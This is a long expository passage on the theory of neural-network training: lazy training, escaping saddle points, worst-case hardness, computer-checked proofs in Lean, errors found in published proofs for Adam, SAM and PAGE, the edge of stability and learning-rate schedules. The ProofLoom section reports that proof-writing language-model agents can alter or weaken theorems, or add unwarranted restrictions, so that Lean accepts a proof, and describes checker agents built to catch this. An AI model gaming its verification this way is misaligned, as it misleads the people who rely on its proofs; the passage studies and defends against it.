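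The most important objection to this route concerns what such networks learn. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the effect comes from the scale of the output, and that width is only one way to produce it. For almost any model whose output starts near zero, multiplying that output by 100 means the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the data. Over that short distance, the model is nearly a linear function of its weights, so training it is nearly a convex problem. Chizat and colleagues call this lazy training.

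Chizat and colleagues then tested whether lazy training is desirable. In one experiment, they trained a network with one hidden layer on data generated by a smaller network of three units. With small initial weights, the larger network's units turned to match the original three. With large initial weights, it trained lazily and also reached nearly zero training loss, but it did worse on new data. Convolutional networks for image recognition also got worse as they became lazier, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

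A lazy network fits its data with the features it started with. Ordinary networks also learn features, meaning that their inner layers come to respond to new patterns in the input, and Zhao likewise warns that a theorem about the lazy regime may not explain this. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite follow-up results on three-layer networks that go beyond the nearly convex regime, so not all theory about wide networks has this limitation. But the theorems that give the cleanest guarantee of zero training loss do have it, and they also place almost no condition on the labels. Du and colleagues' result holds even if the labels are random, in which case nothing the network learns from them would help on new data.

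### Saddle points and the time to leave a valley

Another approach is to prove only that training does not end at a saddle point, even if the weights move far from their starting values. The two-weight network has a saddle point at a = b = 0. Exact gradient descent converges to it if training starts with a = −b and the learning rate is small. But the loss curves downwards in the direction a = b, so a small displacement in that direction, which SGD's noise can supply, grows by a factor of about 1 + 2η per step. With η = 0.01, a displacement of one millionth grows to a tenth in about 580 steps.

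Mathematicians have proved that SGD with a shrinking learning rate avoids saddle points with probability one, apart from degenerate cases. This removes the obstacle in the two-weight network, where every local minimum is global, but not in the double well, where the obstacle is a local minimum.

Noise can also carry SGD out of a local minimum, given enough steps. In *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues showed that with a fixed learning rate η, the expected number of steps to get close to a global minimum grows roughly as exp(E/η), where E depends on the noise and on the barriers between valleys. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, climbing from a loss of f₁ to a loss of f₂ adds 2(f₂ − f₁)/σ² to E, and descending adds nothing.

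For the double well, the climb from 0.946 to the top of the hump is about 0.158. With σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the exponential is about 23. With η = 0.01, it is about 5 × 10¹³. These figures leave out a multiplying factor, but they show that a small learning rate, which makes the convergence theorems apply and reduces the effect of noise, also makes escape from a poor valley exponentially slower.

When a loss has more than two valleys, the expected time to reach the global minimum may depend mostly on an indirect route. Azizian and colleagues studied a function of two weights with three valleys, starting SGD in the middle one. The global minimum lies on one side, but SGD sometimes falls first into a deep valley on the other side, and climbing out of it accounts for most of the expected time. In 500 runs at each of several learning rates, the average time grew exponentially with 1/η, at close to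 the predicted rate. The formula explains what makes a loss hard to minimise, but it does not give a developer a usable number of steps for a large network, because that would require knowing the depths of the valleys that training might enter.

### Hardness in the worst case

Each of these guarantees needs some favourable condition because training a neural network is computationally hard in general. As Allen-Zhu and colleagues note, Blum and Rivest proved about thirty years earlier that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm that worked in every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The wide-network theorems avoid this result by letting the network grow with the data.

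Parity functions are a more specific obstacle. Each one outputs whether the number of ones in a secret subset of the n input bits is odd. A small network can compute this exactly. But any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average gradient contains very little information about which of the 2ⁿ subsets is the right one. A result Kearns proved in 1998 implies that gradient descent on the expected loss cannot learn every parity function in a number of steps polynomial in n. Others have extended it to SGD, with limits on batch size and numerical precision. This does not contradict the wide-network theorems, because a network can fit a thousand examples of a parity function and still do no better than chance on new ones.

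Gradient descent can fail on such tasks without getting stuck in bad local minima, as Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. They start from deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another; the two-weight network is the smallest example. All local minima of these networks' squared error are global, but the networks can compute only linear functions, so none of their tasks is hard in this sense. Furman and colleagues replace the chain of matrices with a tree. Each node combines the results from its branches in a way that is linear in each one separately, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. These tree tensor networks can compute any logical formula that uses each variable once, including parity, so the hardness result applies to them too.

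Furman and colleagues proved two theorems about the expected squared error of these networks and checked the proofs in Lean. Both theorems assume that some setting of the weights computes the target exactly.

- Every local minimum is a global minimum with zero loss, provided that no smaller weights, measured by their sum of squares, compute the same function.
- At any stationary point that is not a global minimum, the network is rank-deficient, which means that a smaller network of the same shape could compute the same function.

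The condition on the size of the weights in the first theorem is necessary, and Furman and colleagues give a counterexample to the theorem without it. But the condition is not very restrictive for training, because if the weights meet it at the start of a run in very small steps, they continue to meet it.

The theorems hold for parity as well as for easy targets, so a proof that a loss has no bad local minima does not show that training will succeed in a reasonable time. Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddle points cause the difficulty. In the parity task on all n bits, they find a saddle point where the network gives equal weight to both answers. Within a small distance s of that point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times s to the power n/2 + 1. For 32 bits and s = 0.1, that limit is 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant. At the saddle point of the two-weight network, the loss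 falls in proportion to s².

The Lean proofs do not cover this part of the argument. The flatness result has an ordinary written proof, and the link from flatness to slow training is a conjecture. Furman and colleagues leave open how long SGD, with its noise, would take to escape such a saddle point.

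## What a computer-checked proof adds, and what it leaves unchecked

The contraction theorem for strongly convex losses takes only a few lines to state in Lean. TorchLean's *Gradient Descent* contains it as `step_norm_sq_le`. Like any formal theorem about an optimiser, it consists of a model of the algorithm, a list of hypotheses and a conclusion. A theorem about SGD also needs a model of the randomness.

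### The contraction theorem in Lean

The algorithm is a function called step, which takes a learning rate η, a map g and a point x, and returns x − ηg(x). The hypotheses are that η is not negative, that g is strongly monotone with parameter μ, and that g is L-Lipschitz. The conclusion is the same as in the derivation by hand. For every x and y, taking one step from each multiplies the squared distance between them by at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L². The points can lie in any real inner product space, so the theorem covers any number of weights.

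The statement puts no upper limit on η, so the factor can exceed 1. A further theorem in TorchLean proves convergence under the assumption that the factor is at least 0 and below 1. Repeated steps then shrink the squared distance to a reference point geometrically.

Applying the theorem to training requires a proof that the gradient of the particular loss is strongly monotone and Lipschitz. TorchLean's *Smooth + Strongly Convex ⇒ Strongly Monotone Gradient (Bridge Lemma)* derives strong monotonicity from strong convexity and differentiability. It leaves deriving the Lipschitz condition from smoothness to later work, so for now the user has to supply that condition separately.

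The same file documents a convention that could mislead readers. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, assigns every function a gradient at every point, using 0 where no derivative exists. For example, a loss equal to w when w is negative and 2w when it is positive has a corner at 0 and keeps falling to the left, yet its Mathlib gradient at the corner is 0. A formal theorem that training reaches a point with zero gradient could therefore be true of a run that stops at that corner. ReLU units produce corners like this, so it matters whether a theorem also assumes differentiability.

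TorchLean can run Adam and AdamW as programs, as George and colleagues describe, but the contraction theorem covers only the plain gradient step.

### Writing down the randomness

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that two classic reinforcement-learning algorithms converge. One of them, linear temporal-difference learning, estimates the future reward from each state as a weighted sum of the state's features and adjusts the weights after every move to the next state.

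In Zhang's formal version, a run depends on ω, an infinite sequence of such moves. The weights start at a given value, and each later value follows from the update rule and the next move in ω. The randomness is a probability distribution over all the infinite sequences, which Lean constructs from the probabilities of single moves. The hypotheses are that the process can get from any state to any other and has no fixed period, that no feature is a weighted sum of the others, and that the learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. Under these hypotheses, for almost every ω, the weights converge to the solution of a particular system of linear equations.

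The range of ν is a by-product of the proof technique, and a written proof already covers ν = 1. The technique relies on a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund, and Zhang formalised a special case of that theorem. Suppose a non-negative quantity shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − αₜ at step t, apart from an error of at most a constant times αₜ². If the αₜ add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, the quantity goes to zero with probability one.

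Steps that take one line on paper can take many more in Lean. For example, Zhang needed about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, to compute the average of a future update given the past.

Such steps are worth the effort because written proofs about SGD can go wrong there. Wang, Li and Yuan (2026), in *ProofLoom*, point out that unbiasedness is usually assumed for fixed weights, but the proof applies it to the current weights, which are random because they depend on earlier samples. This is valid if each sample is independent of the earlier ones, but it can fail if samples are reused. For example, take the loss w²/2 and the sampled gradient w + Z, where Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and use the same Z at every step. At any fixed w, the sampled gradient averages w, which is the true gradient. But with a small learning rate, the weight converges to −Z, where the loss is 1/2 instead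 of its minimum, 0. Wang and colleagues found that one theorem in Lan's 2020 textbook on stochastic optimisation, read literally, allows this kind of reuse, and that a five-step run violates its bound.

### What has been formalised so far

Most formal proofs about optimisers concern convex losses and exact gradients. Li, Wang and colleagues built the Lean library optlib, described in *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (2024). It covers gradient descent, its extension to losses with corners, and Nesterov's accelerated method. For smooth convex losses, the gap between the current loss and the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps of gradient descent, and in proportion to 1/k² with Nesterov's method.

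*First-Order Methods for Smooth Convex Optimization in Isabelle/HOL* (Lyu, August 2026) added a library for Isabelle, another proof assistant. The library mainly covers projected gradient descent, which moves the weights back into an allowed set after each step. Under strong convexity, the distance to the minimum shrinks geometrically. A lemma in *Theory Projected_Gradient_Descent_Linear_Rate* shows that the shrinking factor is below 1 for any positive learning rate and any positive μ. That lemma alone cannot establish convergence, since gradient descent diverges on a simple quadratic if the learning rate is too large. The theorem that proves the contraction must therefore assume a limit on the learning rate.

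AI systems now write some of these proofs. AutoOPT, the system described in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026), produced 7,384 lines of Lean containing ten theorems about an accelerated gradient method.

Formal work on random algorithms began in proof assistants other than Lean. Zhang reports that Vajjha and co-authors used Rocq (then called Coq) and Chevallier used Isabelle to formalise a theorem by Dvoretzky on the convergence of noisy iterative methods. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Lean proof by Cassie for SGD with bounded noise, and their own collection also covers non-convex losses.

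| Setting | Gradients or samples | Formal work | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone, Lipschitz map | Exact | TorchLean | Distance shrinks geometrically |
| Convex loss | Exact | Li and colleagues | Rate for the loss |
| Smooth convex loss, with constraints | Exact | Lyu | Rate for the loss; geometric if strongly convex |
| Reinforcement learning with finitely many states | Random moves between states | Zhang | Convergence with probability one |
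| Convex and smooth non-convex losses | Mostly random samples | Wang and colleagues | Bounds on loss, gradient or regret |

In the non-convex cases, the theorems still bound only a gradient.

### ProofLoom

Zhang completed the reinforcement-learning project in three months of part-time work, starting with no knowledge of Lean and using language models as tutors and search engines. In November 2025 Zhang judged that the models could not yet do such a project alone, mainly because they could not reliably turn a written theorem into a formal one. By September 2026 Wang and colleagues had a system, ProofLoom, that did this without human help. Its language-model agents take a published algorithm, its main theorem and the written proof, and write the definitions, statement and proof in Lean.

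An agent that is stuck on a proof can make progress by changing the theorem. It can assume a fact that the source derives, or weaken the conclusion, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the changed theorem. ProofLoom therefore has one agent propose a change and another, called Judge, compare it with the source. Judge can allow a new premise if the source also assumes it, but if the source derives it, the agents have to prove it. Other agents, grouped as Planner–Audit, break the written argument into smaller claims and check whether the Lean proof follows that argument.

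Wang and colleagues compared ProofLoom with six other systems on fifteen tasks, ten from Lan's textbook and five from research papers. All used the same language model, GPT-5.5, and had up to 48 hours per task. Reviewers scored each formalisation from 1 to 7 for faithfulness and completeness. ProofLoom averaged 6.3 on the textbook tasks and 6.4 on the papers, against 4.9 and 5.0 for the next best system. GPT-5.5 without a specialised system around it averaged 2.8 on both. A score of 3 means that a core part of the algorithm's meaning is missing and the main derivation is incomplete.

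To see what Judge contributes, they collected 43 points at which a formalisation had got stuck and restarted the system from each one.

| Configuration | Correct diagnosis and faithful repair | Partial | Incorrect repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33 | 9 | 1 |
| Without Judge | 29 | 8 | 6 |
| Without Planner–Audit | 29 | 13 | 1 |

Removing either component reduced the number of successes by four, but only removing Judge increased the number of incorrect repairs. The counts are small, and the experiment tested repairs at selected obstacles, not whole formalisations. Still, the results support the idea that an agent under pressure to finish a proof needs a separate check on what it is proving.

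The full collection has 33 formalisations: 22 from the textbook, eight from research papers and three from research notes. Together they contain 490,693 lines of Lean specific to the algorithms, with none of the placeholders that Lean allows for missing proofs. About 76,000 of those lines, for one unpublished result, are not yet public.

The work also exposed 28 discrepancies in the published sources, affecting 22 of the 33 formalisations. Later versions of the sources had already corrected three of them. The discrepancies include wrong formulas, gaps in proofs, and places where the proof analyses a different algorithm from the printed one. For example, MARS, an optimiser for large models, caps the size of its gradient estimate before adding it to a running average, but the proof leaves out the cap. If the cap is 1, the running average is 0, the new estimate is 2 and the two are weighted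 equally, the next average is 0.5 in the algorithm but 1 in the proof.

Another case is PAGE, a method for non-convex losses. Its theorem allows any learning rate up to a limit, but its formula for the number of steps assumes the rate is at that limit. For the loss w²/2, with a starting point of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the theorem implies that a run of 100 steps gives an expected gradient of at most 0.1. The gradient actually stays above 0.9 throughout that run.

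A developer who cited the PAGE theorem with a small learning rate would be relying on a false guarantee. It is easy to fix the statement by making the number of steps depend on the actual learning rate. Wang and colleagues say that most of their 28 entries show a faulty step or formula and do not refute the final convergence theorem.

### A premise at the wrong scale

One of the discrepancies concerns sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The paper that introduced it, by Foret and colleagues, contains a theorem about performance on new data. The theorem assumes that adding random Gaussian noise to the trained weights does not lower the expected loss on average, when the noise in each weight has standard deviation ρ. The proof then uses the same assumption for a smaller standard deviation,

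σ = ρ / (√k (1 + √(log(n)/k)))

where k is the number of weights and n the number of training examples. Nothing in the theorem justifies the switch.

Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with one weight:

ℓ(x) = 0.5 − 0.2 cos x + 0.1 cos 2x

At x = 0 this loss is 0.4, the top of a shallow bump. It dips to 0.35 near x = ±1.05, then climbs to 0.8 at x = ±π. Noise with a small spread mostly lands in the dips and lowers the average loss, while noise with a large spread also reaches the regions of higher loss and raises the average.

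The averages follow from the mean of cos(ax) under Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, which is exp(−a²s²/2). With ρ = 2, the average loss is 0.5 − 0.2e⁻² + 0.1e⁻⁸, or about 0.473, which is above 0.4, so the theorem's premise holds. With n = 16, the formula gives σ ≈ 0.75. The average loss is then about 0.382, which is below 0.4, so the premise the proof needs is false.

In a large network, the two scales are much farther apart. With a billion weights, ρ is about 30,000 times as large as σ.

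The counterexample shows that a step of the proof fails, but not that the theorem is false. The error was found because the formalisation needed the missing premise as an extra hypothesis, which Judge flagged. The proof becomes sound if it assumes from the start that noise of standard deviation σ does not lower the loss, but anyone applying the theorem then has a different condition to verify.

### Adam's convergence proof

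The best-known error of this kind is in the paper that introduced Adam. Kingma and Ba's 2014 regret bound implied that, for convex losses, Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters. In 2018, Reddi, Kale and Kumar's *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* identified a mistake in the proof and gave a convex problem on which Adam fails.

In one version of their example, a single weight w lies between −1 and 1, and the loss cycles through 3w, −w and −w. The three losses add up to w, so the best fixed choice is w = −1. Suppose Adam uses the current gradient without averaging it over time, and updates its average of squared gradients by v ← 0.1v + 0.9g². After a few cycles, √v is about 2.86, 1.31 and 1.04 at the three steps. Adam divides the gradients 3, −1 and −1 by these numbers, so it changes w by about −1.05η, +0.76η and +0.97η. These changes add up to about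 +0.68η per cycle, which eventually moves w to 1, the worst possible value. From then on, the regret grows by about 2 every three steps. Plain SGD changes w by −η per cycle, which is the right direction.

Adam fails because it shrinks the one large, informative gradient almost to the size of the two small ones. The setting that gives v such a short memory is far from the usual one, but Reddi and colleagues also constructed failures for the usual settings, using rarer and larger gradients.

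The mistake is in the cancellation step. In the SGD proof, the squared distances from successive steps cancel. In Adam's version, each distance is weighted by that step's √v/η, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. The proof can bound what remains if √v/η never falls from one step to the next. But v is a running average, so it falls after a large gradient. In the example, √v drops from 2.86 to 1.31 in one step. A proof assistant would have listed the requirement that √v/η never falls as a goal, and nobody could have proved it.

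Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest value √v has reached so far, and proved a regret bound for it. Wang and colleagues show that this proof also relies on a cancellation that the theorem's conditions do not support, this time because the weight β₁ on past gradients can go up and down during the run. With β₁ values of 0.9, 0 and 0.9, one expression exceeds its supposed upper bound by about 6.4. Reddi and colleagues had already acknowledged a missing factor in a 2019 revision, which replaces a coefficient of 1/(2(1 − β₁)) with 1/(1 − β₁)², making this part of the bound twenty times as large at the usual β₁ of 0.9.

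Later proofs for the original Adam use different assumptions. In *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020), Défossez, Bottou and colleagues assumed a smooth, possibly non-convex loss and bounded sampled gradients. They proved that if Adam's settings are chosen to suit the number of steps T, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen step shrinks roughly in proportion to log(T)/√T. In *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules* (2022), Yushun Zhang and colleagues observed that in the 2018 counterexamples, Adam's settings are fixed first and the problem is then chosen to make them fail. They proved that, for a given problem, Adam gets close to stationary points if v has a long enough memory. The length needed depends on the problem, so a developer cannot take a safe setting directly from the theorem.

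### How a correct formal proof can mislead

Lean would have rejected the bad step in the faulty proofs for Adam, AMSGrad and SAM, but it cannot detect when a formal statement means something other than what its readers think.

The most direct problem is a mismatch between the formal definitions and the written ones. Furman and colleagues check their theorems on tree tensor networks in Lean. Their paper defines the network's function as a chain of operations passed from node to node, but their Lean code defines it as one large sum. They prove that the two definitions agree in ordinary mathematical prose, not in Lean, so human readers have to check the link between the Lean theorem and the published one.

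A definition can also contain a hidden assumption. Zhang's model of the learning algorithm contains only the starting value and the update rule. If it also required the weights to approach the solution, the convergence theorem would be trivial to prove, yet its statement could look the same. In a milder case from the ProofLoom experiment, the system without Judge added a restriction to a definition used in the theorem for one textbook algorithm, though nothing in the source's assumptions implied it. The theorem then covered fewer cases, and someone who read only the final statement could easily have missed this.

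A theorem is also true but empty if nothing can satisfy its hypotheses. The contraction theorem has harmless cases of this. When μ = 2, L = 1 and η = 1, for example, its factor is −2, so it appears to bound a squared distance by a negative number. No contradiction follows, because no map can change between two distinct points by both at least twice the distance between them and at most that distance. A less obvious case would be a theorem about SGD that assumes both strong convexity and a single bound on the gradient over the whole space of weights. These assumptions are incompatible, so one could prove anything from them, including that training reaches zero loss in a single step.

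Finally, a theorem can assume the very claim about the world that is in dispute. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) study AI agents that repeatedly revise their own code. They prove that if a quality score cannot exceed 1 and each round of revision raises it, the gains must shrink towards zero. They then consider a model whose weights are frozen while the software around it can change. They assume that such changes can enlarge the set of revisions the agent can reach, and that the weights set an ultimate ceiling on quality. From these assumptions they conclude that freezing the weights guarantees a ceiling but not steady behaviour on the way to it.

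Lean confirms the algebra, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state plainly that it does not certify either assumption. Both assumptions are empirical claims, and the researchers propose an experiment to test the first but do not run it. A reader who saw only "machine-checked in Lean" might well think the conclusion about AI agents had been proved.

Formalising the argument was still useful. The researchers had conjectured that picking the best output from several agents could beat the best single agent's ceiling, but work on the Lean proof turned up a counterexample in which two agents reach different answers of equal quality.

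### Checking the statement

The risk that a theorem is empty is the simplest to address. Its author can add a non-vacuity witness, a concrete example with a formal proof that it meets the hypotheses. Lyu does this with one-variable quadratics on the whole line, a half-line and a bounded interval. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues include witnesses for some of their hypotheses. A witness shows only that a theorem applies to something. The quadratics show that Lyu's assumptions don't contradict each other, but they are no evidence that a language model's loss meets those assumptions.

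Independent checkers guard against a different problem, proof code that appears to compile but does not validly prove the advertised statement. In *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, a separate program called a comparator rebuilt an approved file of statements and the file of solutions, exported both, and checked the solutions again with Lean's kernel. This check makes it harder for an AI system to alter a theorem while proving it, but it does not show whether the approved statements were the right ones.

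Someone has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it relies on, with the source to check that they match. In the ProofLoom evaluation, for example, a human expert and a language model scored each formalisation independently, and a second expert settled any disagreement. The scoring rules capped the score of an unfaithful formalisation, however polished its proof. One with the wrong algorithm could score at most 3, and one that assumed a central step at most 5. The second expert looked only at disagreements, so errors that both initial reviewers missed would have gone undetected.

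ProofLoom's reviewers are all language models, and Wang and colleagues warn that repeated errors of judgement can move the assumptions or conclusions away from the source. A developer who wants to cite one of its theorems in a safety case can rely on Lean to check the hundreds of thousands of lines of proof, but an expert who knows the algorithm still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter.

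## Whether real training behaves as the assumptions say

Only measurements on actual networks can show whether a training run meets a theorem's hypotheses. Some researchers check whether the inequalities used in a proof hold as a network trains. Others compare a network's loss curve with the curve given by a theorem's bound. The inequalities often fail, but one bound from convex theory has much the same shape as the loss curves of language models.

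### Measuring what the proofs need

Nobody needs an experiment to learn that a deep network's loss is non-convex. But a proof may use convexity only at the weights a run visits. The main step in the convex bound for SGD is the inequality

g(w)·(w − w\*) ≥ F(w) − F(w\*)

where g(w) is the gradient at the current weights and w\* is the minimum. It requires the slope along the line to the minimum to be steep enough to account for the whole remaining gap in loss.

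One group of optimisation researchers tested this on real training runs with a convexity ratio, which divides the left-hand side by the right-hand side over the course of a run. The true minimum w\* is unknown, so they had to use another setting of the weights as a reference. For a convex loss, the ratio is at least 1. A ratio between 0 and 1 gives a weaker bound on the average loss over the run, and at 0.5 the bound doubles. If the ratio is negative, on balance a small move straight towards the reference weights would have raised the loss, even though the loss at those weights was lower. The proof then gives no bound.

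| Training task | Convexity ratio | Bound on the average loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Above 0.5 | Less than twice the convex bound |
| BERT (a model that fills in missing words) | Above 0.1 | Less than ten times the convex bound |
| GPT-2 (an early model that predicts the next token) | Negative | None |
| ImageNet (a large photograph collection) | Negative | None |

The loss looked convex over the short distance between consecutive steps, but convexity failed over the longer distances that matter for a claim about reaching a minimum.

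The same group estimated the smoothness constant L by dividing the change in a sample's gradient from one step to the next by the distance the weights had moved. With well-tuned learning rates, many of the estimates lay between 1,000 and 1,000,000. If L is a million, the theorems for smooth losses allow a learning rate of at most about two millionths. The true L could be higher, because the estimates cover only points on the training path. The estimates also rose when the learning rate fell, so L did not behave like a fixed property of the loss.

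Third, they measured the update correlation. After each step, they computed the gradient at the new weights on a fresh sample and took its dot product with the step just made. A negative value means the loss is still falling in the direction of travel when the step ends. Proofs based on the descent lemma usually require a learning rate of at most 1/L. With exact gradients, the gradient then changes by no more than its initial length during a step, so the update correlation cannot be positive.

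On simple convex problems, the update correlation was negative on average, as expected, but it was positive in every deep-learning run except one. The exception was GPT-2 trained on a text collection called the Pile, where the correlation became positive when the researchers shuffled the data or switched to another collection.

The loss can fall even when the update correlation is positive. For the loss cw²/2, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηc. If ηc = 1.5, a step from w = 1 lands at −0.5. The loss falls to a quarter of its value, but the downhill direction at −0.5 is back the way the weight came, so the update correlation is positive. The descent lemma still guarantees this decrease, because η is below 2/c. The measurements therefore suggest that networks train while bouncing between the walls of a narrow valley, at learning rates above the range most of the proofs cover.

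It is possible to avoid the smoothness assumption by changing the optimiser. Suppose the optimiser proposes a step Δ, and the program multiplies it by a random number s drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1. Integration by parts then gives, under mild conditions,

E[F(w + sΔ)] − F(w) = E[g(w + sΔ)·Δ]

so the expected change in loss equals an expected dot product exactly, whatever the curvature. When the researchers trained GPT-2 this way, using SGD with momentum and then AdamW, the running total of these dot products closely followed the change in loss. An analysis built on this identity would cover the modified optimiser, but not the ordinary one.

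Theorists have also tried weaker versions of smoothness. One popular version lets the curvature grow with the gradient g, up to L₀ + L₁‖g‖ for fixed constants L₀ and L₁. *A Theoretical Study of the (L₀,L₁)-Smoothness Condition in Deep Learning* (Cooper, 2024) finds that feedforward networks with two or more layers do not satisfy this condition either. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², for example, the gradient is zero wherever ab = 1, so the condition would limit the curvature there to L₀. But the largest curvature at such a point is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at a = b = 1, about 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1, and grows without limit farther along the curve.

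Smooth non-convex theory also has trouble explaining momentum, which replaces each gradient with a running average of recent ones and often speeds up training. Kim and Yun study three optimisers with momentum, each at its best constant learning rate, in *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization*. They prove lower bounds on the average gradient that can exceed the upper bounds for the same optimisers without momentum, so momentum can look harmful by this measure. A developer who chose an optimiser by comparing such guarantees could easily choose the slower one.

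### The edge of stability

The sharpness of a loss at given weights is its largest curvature in any direction. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η swings back and forth ever more widely if the sharpness is above 2/η. For a learning rate of 0.01, this threshold is 200.

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported that when they trained neural networks by gradient descent on the full data set, the sharpness rose to roughly this threshold, 2/η, and then stayed close to it. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

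The descent lemma guarantees a decrease of η(1 − Lη/2)‖g‖², where L must be at least as large as the sharpness. At the edge of stability, this quantity is therefore zero or negative. Lowering the learning rate does not reliably restore the guarantee. For example, if a pilot run with η = 0.01 reaches a sharpness of 200, halving the learning rate raises the stability threshold to 400, and the sharpness can climb towards it. This would also explain why the smoothness estimates in the previous experiments rose when the learning rate fell.

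The two-weight loss √(1 + x²y²) shows how training can cross the threshold without diverging. *Rod Flow* (2026) uses it to compare models of gradient descent. Every point with y = 0 is a minimum, where the loss is 1 and the sharpness is x². With η = 0.5, the threshold is 4, so minima with x above 2 are unstable.

The run starts at x = 3, y = 0.01, where the sharpness is about 9. At every step y changes sign and grows, and after four steps the loss has risen from 1.00 to 2.32. But whenever y is not zero, each step also moves x towards zero, where the valley is wider. By the ninth step x is below 2, the swings die down, and the run settles at about x = 1.85, where the sharpness is 3.4. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, would have gone to the minimum near x = 3. In this example, the learning rate determines which minimum the run reaches as well as how quickly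 it gets there.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen and colleagues turned this mechanism into an equation for the average path. Suppose the weights alternate between w̄ + xu and w̄ − xu, where u is the sharpest direction and w̄ is the midpoint. Expand the gradient at both points and average. The terms proportional to x cancel, but those proportional to x² do not:

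average gradient ≈ ∇F(w̄) + (x²/2) ∇S(w̄)

The second term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and it pushes harder when the swings are wider. If the sharpness rises above 2/η, the swings grow until they push it down again. The central flow sets the swings to the size that keeps the sharpness from exceeding 2/η. This amounts to following the gradient flow within the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η (*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, 2026).

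Cohen and colleagues found that the central flow closely matched the averaged path of gradient descent for many architectures and data sets. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives this flow as the limit of gradient descent in one regime, by expanding the equations in a small parameter. The central flow leaves out the time the swings take to respond. *Edge Flow* (2026) shows that this delay makes the sharpness first overshoot 2/η and then oscillate around it. When several directions reach this threshold together, the sharpness settles somewhat above it.

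This work describes training much better than the descent lemma does, but it also limits what other theorems can tell us about training. Several results for non-convex losses, including Furman and colleagues' argument that weights keep meeting their size condition, are about gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues report that gradient descent stays close to gradient flow while the sharpness is below 2/η and takes a different path afterwards. Even before that point, the existing bounds on the distance between the two grow exponentially with time. A theorem about gradient flow may therefore describe a different final model from the one that training produces.

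### A convex bound for the final weights

In 2023, Defazio and colleagues proved a convex bound for SGD that covers the final weights instead of the average, and that lets the learning rate change during training according to a preset schedule. Write ηₖ for the learning rate at step k, Sₖ for the sum of the learning rates from step k to the last step T, and Qₖ for the sum of their squares. If the loss is convex and the mean squared size of the sampled gradients is at most G², then

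E[F(w_T)] − F(w\*) ≤ D²/(2S₁) + (G²/2)(Q₁/S₁ + R)

where D is again the distance from the starting weights to w\*, and R is the sum of ηₖQₖ/(SₖSₖ₊₁) over all steps before the last.

Without R, this is the earlier bound on the average loss, with a varying learning rate. R is the extra term needed to bound the loss at the final weights. To derive it, the proof repeats the SGD argument for the steps from k onwards, using the weights at step k in place of the minimum. This part of the run starts at those weights, so the initial distance is zero and the D² term disappears. The average loss from step k onwards therefore exceeds the loss at step k by at most G²Qₖ/(2Sₖ) in expectation. Combining these bounds for every k relates the average loss to the final loss.

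With a constant learning rate, R is roughly η times the logarithm of the number of steps. Lowering the rate at the end of the run removes the logarithm. The table applies the bound to the earlier example, with D = 10, G = 1 and 10,000 steps. The formula for the constant schedule comes from Schaipp and colleagues' paper, discussed below, and the formulas for the other schedules come from Bu and colleagues.

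| Schedule | Best peak learning rate | Bound on the final loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.030 | 0.33 |
| Constant, then a linear fall to zero over the last fifth | 0.051 | 0.22 |
| Cosine (a smooth fall to zero along half a cosine wave) | 0.097 | 0.21 |
| Linear fall to zero over the whole run | 0.100 | 0.20 |

The schedule in the second row is called warmup-stable-decay, because in practice developers also raise the learning rate gradually at the start. The fall at the end is called the cooldown. Developers adopted this schedule and the cosine schedule through trial and error, before anyone connected them to this bound.

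### Comparing the bound with real loss curves

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, plotted the bound next to loss curves from a language model with 210 million weights and found very similar shapes. In both plots, the loss under the warmup-stable-decay schedule falls slowly while the learning rate is constant, then drops sharply when the cooldown begins and ends close to the loss under the cosine schedule. The bound also implies that the cosine schedule needs about twice the peak learning rate, as in the table above, and developers had found the same in practice.

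Schaipp and colleagues set D and G to 1 when they drew the bound, so only its shape can be compared with the real curves, and it does not predict the loss itself. They also trained the language model with AdamW, although the theorem covers only SGD. They found similar patterns in an image classifier trained by SGD with momentum, so the match is not specific to AdamW or to text.

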